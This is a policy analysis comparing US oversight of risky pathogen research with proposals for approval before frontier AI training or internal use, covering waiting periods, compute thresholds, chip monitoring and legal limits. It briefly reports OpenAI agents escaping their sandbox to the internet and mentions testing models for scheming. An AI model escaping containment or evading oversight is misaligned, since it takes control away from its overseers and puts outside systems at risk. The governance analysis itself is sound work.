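| Rule | Who needs approval | What triggers review | Who decides | What enforces the decision |
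|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Researchers with federal funding | Work expected to enhance influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | Funding agency | No federal money |
| 2017 framework | Applicants for HHS funding | Work expected to involve an enhanced pandemic pathogen | Funding agency, after advice from a departmental group | Refusal of funds, conditions in the grant |
| 2024 policy | Researchers with federal funding | A wider range of risky experiments | Funding agency, after a review by the institution | Loss of funding |
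| May 2025 order | Nobody can apply while the suspension lasts | Work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research | Funding agency | Suspension of funding |
| July 2026 policy | Researchers with federal life sciences funding, and applicants for it | Work that might lead to one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society | Funding agency, after a recommendation from the new board | Loss of funding, and no new funds for up to five years |
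| Select Agent Program | Any laboratory | Possession, use or transfer of a listed pathogen | CDC or the Department of Agriculture | Law and inspections |

### Waiting for rules

These reviews have delayed research, but the longest waits came before any reviewer looked at a project. The two bird flu projects waited more than three years from the 2014 pause to their approval. The government had stopped the work before it had a procedure for deciding which projects could resume. A backlog of applications cannot explain the delay, since only three went through the 2017 framework in its first five years.

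The same thing happened again after NIH suspended funding in June 2025. The order had promised new restrictions within a few months, but Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. When the policy came ten months later, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said the flagged projects would stay paused until the board and detailed guidance were in place. The guidance was due by November 17, but in late November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still described the projects as paused and told institutions to watch for guidance.

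The suspension covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). They had waited about 17 months by late November. A review backlog could follow if all 40 went to the new board at once, because it would have to decide about 13 a month to meet its 90-day target. At four a month, the last project would wait another ten months, even with no new applications.

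### Avoiding review

Researchers sometimes changed their experiments so that the rules no longer applied. The departmental group judged the third influenza proposal acceptable with extra precautions, but GAO reports that NIH funded it only after a revision replaced the risky methods with ones the framework did not cover. If the new methods answered the same question, the rules worked well, because they removed the risk without stopping the research. The 2026 policy requires such changes when a project might otherwise produce a banned outcome.

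Other projects fell outside the definitions used at the time. NIH did not refer a well-known grant on bat coronaviruses for review, because nobody had shown that those viruses infected people and NIH did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to humans. In 2022, Boston University researchers combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus. The Select Agent Program did not cover this work, because its list included combinations of the COVID-19 virus only with the older SARS virus.

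None of this proves that researchers deliberately relabeled projects to escape review. But the departmental group saw only the projects that agencies referred to it, so its records would not include any that an agency had missed. The 2026 policy lets the board randomly audit no more than a quarter of each year's statements that a project needs no review, although the funding agency is supposed to check every proposal.

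### Privately funded research

These rules largely do not apply to a company that pays for its own research and uses no listed pathogen. White House officials could not tell GAO how much research on enhanced pandemic pathogens was privately funded. The government may not know where some private laboratories are. In 2009 GAO recommended that a single body regularly assess the country's high-containment laboratories, but the White House disagreed.

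The 2026 policy closes part of the gap by requiring a university that receives federal money to report risky work it carries out with other funds. A laboratory with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though a refusal may count against it if it later seeks federal funds or contracts. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new statute. The U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a permanent review board, but the board, too, would review only federal funding.

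### Vague rules and incomplete lists

Scientists have complained about vague definitions since the 2017 framework was issued. One expert told GAO that "reasonably anticipated" could mean more likely than not to some readers and certain to others. NIH considered the rule clear, yet its infectious disease institute wrote extra guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases. GAO recommended a clearer standard in 2023 and later reported that HHS had not adopted one as of December 2025.

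The test in the 2026 policy is whether experts would expect a bad outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". This excludes outcomes that are barely possible, but two experts could still disagree about whether a 1 percent chance is non-trivial. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objects that the policy's broad categories could stop work needed to fight infectious diseases. The tuberculosis projects are a good example, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters in an article published by 虎嗅网 that the policy was intended to discourage all research on infectious diseases.

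Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for more oversight, gave the 2024 policy an A minus, partly because it was clearer than earlier rules (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). But he is uneasy about the 2026 policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that he thinks it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

The case for review is that an escape could harm people far from the laboratory who never agreed to the experiment. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in 2025 that an accident could cause a pandemic and that the public should be able to refuse that risk, according to Reason. A university's safety staff have good reason to prevent accidents, but most of the harm from a pandemic would fall on people other than them and the scientist. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP that investing in safer facilities and training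 would be better than prohibiting research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Such investment would reduce accidents but do little to prevent the misuse of published results.

A list of pathogens is much clearer than a broad definition, but it goes out of date. CDC added the combined SARS viruses to its list in November 2021, seven months after an institution voluntarily told it about planned experiments. It left the ordinary COVID-19 virus off because registration and reporting duties would have slowed testing and the development of treatments during the pandemic. Broad definitions can cover new dangers immediately, but scientists have to guess whether the rules apply to their work. The 2026 policy moved from lists to broad definitions, so clear guidance will matter more than it did under the old rules.

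### Compared with training an AI model

Training a frontier model can also cause harm before any sale, as happened when OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May 2026. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites high-risk biological experiments as a precedent for approving training runs in advance. The precedent is weakest on funding, because a university biologist who loses federal grants may have to close the laboratory, but private money pays for most frontier AI. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5 even though President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. A rule for AI training would therefore have to be legally binding regardless of funding, as the Select Agent Program's rules are.

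Regulators would also find it harder to name the danger in advance. CDC can list the Ebola virus before anyone asks to work with it, whereas Belfield notes that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Governments therefore use the amount of computing power as a substitute. This is easier to apply than the biology rules in one respect, because developers can calculate the amount beforehand instead of guessing whether they need approval. But it is a poor predictor of which dangerous abilities the model will have.

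Frontier AI developers should be easier to find than laboratories doing pathogen research. Belfield expected oversight of frontier AI to focus on five to ten companies, which need enormous data centers. Pathogen research takes place in many more laboratories, and Texas A&M Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) warns that genetic engineering methods once limited to the best laboratories are becoming cheap and widely available. With so few AI developers, a reviewer could study each one closely and would be less likely to miss one.

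Delay would set AI developers back more than pathogen researchers, because each model can help build the next. An altered virus may teach scientists something useful for their next experiment, but it cannot design or run that experiment. The flagged pathogen projects have waited 17 months. If a government stopped one company's training for that long while competitors continued at the pace METR measured in November, the best models' time horizon would grow about 26-fold. A government that wanted to require approval for training would therefore have strong reason to set up the reviewers and publish the criteria before it stopped anyone's work.

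## Proposals to require approval before training or internal use

Researchers can use a model while they wait for a release permit. Several recent proposals would require an earlier check, before training or before a model is used to help build its successor.

### The first users of a new model

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), published by Apollo Research in April 2025, predicted that the most advanced models would first be used inside the companies that built them. It based this on the value of AI researchers, a developer's scarcest workers. A model that can do their job may be worth more to the company used internally than sold. Selling it also lets competitors use it. A company that expects the first developer of human-level AI to win most of the market therefore has reason to keep its best model to itself.

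The evidence in 2025 was limited. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These cases show that developers sometimes held models for a long time, but they don't show that the models sped up research.

Better evidence came in November 2026, when METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Apollo's other prediction, that companies would hold back their best models for competitive gain, has less support. Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models that autumn, but *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company wanted to improve its safeguards against misuse first.

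Apollo recommended that each company set up its own board to oversee internal use, limit who can use the strongest models, and test them beforehand for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that their developers don't want). It also recommended that companies share the results with selected government agencies, but it did not propose a government permit.

### Two months before release, or before research

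Suppose a developer takes four months to build each generation of its model and needs each one to build the next. Without review, it completes three generations a year. If a regulator takes two months to review each model before release, the developer still completes three a year, but customers get each one two months later. If the same review must happen before the developer's own researchers can use the model, each cycle takes six months and the developer completes only two a year.

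A backlog would widen the difference. If applications also waited two months for a reviewer, the developer would still complete three generations a year under the release rule, but only three every two years under the research rule.

The example assumes that building always takes four months, that the developer submits only finished models, and that its researchers make no progress on the next generation during the review. The last assumption is much too strong. Suppose AI help doubles the speed of research, roughly as METR found at Anthropic, and researchers lose all of that help during the two-month review. They would still do as much work in that time as they do in one month with AI help. Each cycle would take five months, and the developer would complete 2.4 generations a year.

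In practice, developers would lose less, because they could keep using the previous model. The figure of two is also rough, since ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) presents it as a comparison with the year before. But developers would lose more by waiting if the gap between one model and the next were larger. If a new model were so much better that work done with the old one added little by comparison, the developer would be back to two generations a year.

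A more detailed simulation also found a moderate effect. Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In their simulation, a 60-day wait before each new model could be used to help with research delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were this small because research continued with the best model already in use, which was only slightly less capable than the new one.

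### How a release permit could slow research anyway

A developer waiting for permission to sell a model earns less from it and may have less to spend on research. In an invented example, a developer has sales of $1 billion a month, and a new model would raise them by 20 percent. A two-month delay would cost it $400 million in sales. That is only a sixth of what it would have sold in those months, because customers would keep paying for the old model. It would lose more if customers left for a competitor. Public evidence on the real losses is poor.

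Investors might also become less willing to pay for new data centers. The Straits Times describes Anthropic and its competitors as under pressure from investors to release models quickly. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on November 30, 2026, the day it announced that it had delayed its next training run and would wait before using new models for research. One morning's trading cannot isolate the announcement's effect, but investors apparently did not expect the delays to harm the company much.

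Customers also provide information about where a model fails. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) cites Tom Reed's argument that the data needed for superintelligence in most fields other than coding will come only from using AI throughout the economy. In ronbodkin's own forecast, AI surpasses top experts at nearly all office work in June 2027 if it quickly learns which research results have real value, and in February 2029 if it learns this slowly.

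The 20-month difference shows how much could depend on feedback from real use, but it does not measure what customers' data contributes. A release permit would also delay this feedback only by the length of the review, while customers kept using the previous model.

### Four proposals

In June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding safety tests, and Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework for them. Five months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed rules that would also apply inside laboratories. Belfield had earlier proposed requiring developers to notify the government of large training runs and, later, to get its approval for them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for regulating the company instead of the model.

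| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence required | Sanction | Likely bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | A model trained with over 10^25 operations, by a company with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | A government agency, perhaps only through the courts | The company's tests and risk reports, and an outside evaluator's review | Fines, a ban on deploying more models, limits on existing ones | Qualified evaluators |
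| Amodei's November plan | The start of training or internal use of a new frontier model | The government, with a qualified agency setting the length of the wait | Risk assessments, outside tests, the findings of evaluators inside the company | Blocked training, internal use or release | Evaluators, except for the wait, which needs no reviewer |
| Belfield's proposal | A planned training run above a computing threshold, at first 10^26 operations | A regulator, with outside assessors | A case that the run is acceptably safe, with details of security and testing | A halted run, penalties, loss of access to advanced chips | Assessors who can judge a model before it exists |
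| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | A company that spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research | Left open | Left open, but concerning the whole company | Left open | Officials with technical expertise |

### The comparison with aviation

Amodei thinks frontier AI is best compared to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He would model regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs. The government would be able to block or reverse a model's release if it posed unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse.

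Anthropic's framework is less like the FAA than this suggests, because a developer would not have to wait for a certificate. Release would be, in Biber and Ruhl's terms, permitted until prohibited. The agency would step in if the developer had failed to publish its reports, or if the outside evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, or had too little time or access. It could also act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

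A queue could still form, because a missing evaluation is a violation. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature supply of independent evaluators does not yet exist, but its framework would require developers to start using them within six months of the law's passage. If there were too few evaluators, a developer could be banned from deploying its next model because nobody had been free to examine the last one. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this problem by postponing the requirement until evaluators had capacity.

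One of the framework's optional safeguards would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. This would protect companies from political interference but also prevent the agency from overruling a qualified evaluator who was too lenient. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that companies cannot choose a lenient one.

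The framework covers internal use mainly through reporting. A developer's six-monthly risk report would have to cover any internal model substantially riskier than the ones it sells. Aviation law goes further. An American manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before flying a prototype, and must conduct test flights over open water or sparsely populated areas. Stix and colleagues include experimental aircraft in their review of industries with rules for the research stage.

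A frontier model's nearest equivalent to a test flight is its first run as an agent with tools. A similar permit would let a company run such tests only in an approved, monitored sandbox, and might have prevented the Hugging Face breach. But aviation inspectors know much more about how a prototype might fail, and they can keep people out of the area below it. The OpenAI agents' sandbox was supposed to protect other companies' computers in the same way, but the agents escaped from it.

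### Amodei's waiting period

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. His November plan would require developers to assess a model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, an arrangement that Parekh compares to bank supervision.

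The plan's most unusual part is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. During that time the developer could not use the model to make future frontier models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

The wait differs from a permit because it ends on a fixed date whether or not officials have examined anything, so a shortage of reviewers cannot make it longer. But if the agency began extending the wait until it was satisfied with each model, it would be running an approval system, and companies' schedules would depend on how fast its staff worked.

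As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research aimed at making later models more capable. It may use the model for safety and security work during the wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate. If the most dangerous level of ability were six generations away, which Häggström considers optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days.

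Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more favorable but prefers a longer wait. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. This agrees with Gould and Bostock's result, but both come from the same model of AI progress, so neither confirms the other. Unless the agency extended it, the proposed wait would provide much less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in September.

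Limiting computing power might slow research more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers use no more than 15 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable. It roughly estimates that this would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) judges such a cap about as good as a wait before deployment, or slightly better, and considers combining the two ideal. The cap would take effect immediately, while a wait would have more lasting benefits.

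So far Amodei's plan has had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

### Approving a training run

Belfield proposes phasing in approval for training. Developers would first tell the government about planned frontier training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need permission, as companies do for rocket launches. Applicants would describe the abilities and risks they expected, how they would protect the model's weights, and the tests they planned during and after training. Release could require a separate decision.

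Belfield expected each of the five to ten companies to start one or two frontier runs a year, so the regulator would receive 5 to 20 applications. A team that spent two months on each could decide six a year, so four teams could handle even 20. Developers plan these runs long in advance and could apply while they were still preparing, so much of the review time would not delay the run.

Even a visible delay might matter little if other research continued. Anthropic has postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this "very substantial" in such a close race, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because researchers can keep improving their methods and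 existing models. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If it is roughly right, waiting six weeks for a training permit would slow progress far less than waiting six weeks to use a finished model for research.

The delay was still useful for safety. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times.

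Belfield's estimate of the workload depends on what counts as a training run. OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning when its agents first escaped to the internet in May 2026. A permit for the initial large run would not have covered that stage unless its conditions extended to later training. If every reinforcement learning run needed its own permit, four teams would probably not be enough.

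Under the proposals, a regulator could halt an unauthorized training run and penalize both the developer and the data center. A company that refused oversight could also lose the right to accumulate advanced chips, though this threat would matter less to a company that already had enough.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Drug law regulates each product. This works because drug development is slow and its process changes little from year to year, and because a pill does not suddenly become riskier after it leaves the factory. But a bank's products can suddenly become dangerous if its internal processes fail. An AI developer's safety similarly depends on how it handles all its models, secrets and staff.

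They give examples of risks that permits for individual models would miss. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method before anyone had used it in a model. A developer might combine a powerful agent that lacks knowledge of how to make pathogens and a weaker model that has it. Each could pass its own review even though the combination was dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose whom to regulate but do not choose between light reporting duties and something stricter, so their proposal is not yet a permit system. It could support one in which the government licenses a company to carry out frontier research, inspects its security and monitoring, and suspends the license if they are inadequate. The company would not need a new decision for each model, so frequent updates would not create a backlog. But a regulator that rarely returned after approving the company could miss a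 rapid change in its models.

### Judging a model that doesn't exist yet

Nobody can test a model before training it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's dangerous properties are especially hard to determine during training and may not be settled until training ends. A regulator asked to approve a training run in advance would therefore have to rely partly on the developer's predictions.

Approval could instead depend mainly on the conditions of training. Before training starts, an inspector can check whether the computers have internet access, who can copy the weights, and how quickly staff can stop the run. The FDA similarly lets a company begin human trials before anyone knows whether the drug works, provided the trial limits the danger to participants. Belfield would add tests during training, so that a developer could stop if an unexpected ability appeared. These measures answer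 much of the objection when the risk is an accident or theft, but not when a model behaves well in every test and causes harm later.

### When internal use begins

Kwon and Casper pointed out that experiments can gradually become routine reliance without a clear starting date. Amodei's wait partly avoids this problem, because Anthropic's version begins the wait when training ends and bans use for a particular purpose rather than all use. But developers may keep training a model after their researchers have started using it. They could also improve it in small steps, so that no version is "significantly" more capable than the last. Ten improvements of 3 percent each compound to 34 percent. For the estimates, Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every such step.

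A rolling limit would be harder to avoid. Under elifland and romeo's definition, a developer may use a model for AI research only if it is no more capable than those the developer had trained a certain number of months earlier. With a two-month lag, researchers on June 1 could use models up to the capability the developer had reached by April 1, no matter how many versions it had trained since. Someone would still have to measure capability, and METR's wide margins of error show that this is difficult for closely spaced versions.

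The line between safety research and other research is also unclear. A method that helps a model follow instructions during a long task may make it both safer and more useful. Evaluators inside each company could judge such cases, but they would need a written rule to decide them consistently across developers.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Training compute became a less reliable guide to ability after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. OpenAI had trained the model to reason before answering, and it did better the longer it worked on a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the proposed training threshold of 10^26 operations.

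Counting the operations used to train a model is also difficult, because a developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run, or train a new model with a method that an older model discovered. A law has to specify how much of that earlier computation counts toward the total. If the law instead required approval for models with dangerous abilities, developers would have an incentive not to look for those abilities.

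Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold is easier to check and leaves out small companies. It would need revising less often, because the list of leading developers changes more slowly than their models do. It could still miss a smaller company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

Anthropic's framework would cover only companies that meet both kinds of threshold. A developer that spent $2 billion a year but trained its best model with half of 10^25 operations would be exempt, although Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover it. Anthropic would have the agency review the criteria at least once a year and might later add a threshold based on capabilities. AI is progressing so quickly that the agency would need the power to act sooner than a yearly review.

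### Monitoring large computing sites

A company could break any of these rules secretly, since the work happens in its own data centers. Belfield suggests giving auditors anonymized reports on how the largest sites use their chips. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not reply in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing, which would protect the company's secrets. Inspectors could visit to check that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

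Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that developers report how they divide their computing power among AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland argues that even a simple delay on internal use requires these audited reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden research on unmonitored computers.

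Chip monitoring would work best against large violations. Thousands of copies of a new model running experiments day and night would use a noticeable amount of computing power, but a researcher asking it for one idea would not. Evaluators would have to examine records of who had used the model and why to catch such small violations. A regulator might reasonably accept a few forbidden questions if it could prevent large-scale automated research.

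### Competitors abroad

An American permit would not bind developers in China. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The 126-day delay in Gould and Bostock's simulation is shorter than that lead, but Raschka's index put the best Chinese open model only 93 days behind in December 2026. On that measure, American companies could lose the lead before reaching superintelligence if they waited while Chinese companies continued at full speed.

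Chinese developers might slow down too, however. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slower American progress would leave them with weaker models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers the lead in months less important than computing power, and the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. As AI takes over more research, extra chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. That advantage would shrink if China obtained many more advanced chips, so Parrack's argument depends on export controls.

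These arguments suggest that a wait of two or three months would be acceptable, but they do not justify a slowdown of several years. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take that long and would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Belfield proposes an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would inspect frontier AI projects. Only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. This would give governments a strong reason to take part, though a weaker one if their own companies could make the chips.

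### Whether the law allows it

A federal agency would have trouble requiring approval for frontier training or internal use without a new statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. Whether to require permits for frontier AI would very likely be such a question. States could pass their own laws in the meantime. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas.

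A new statute might also face a First Amendment challenge, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a license before posting encryption source code online. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent, but in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

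A developer could claim the same protection for publishing a model's weights. The claim would be weaker than Bernstein's, because nobody can read ideas in trillions of numbers the way programmers can read them in source code. It would be weaker still for training or internal use, because the company publishes nothing. A permit requirement for training or internal use may therefore be easier to defend in court against this claim than one for release.

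Courts would also review how the government made its decisions. One option in Anthropic's framework would require the agency to sue before blocking a model. In an emergency it could act at once, but the order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Amodei similarly wants a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports giving the government power to block training and internal use, but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature.
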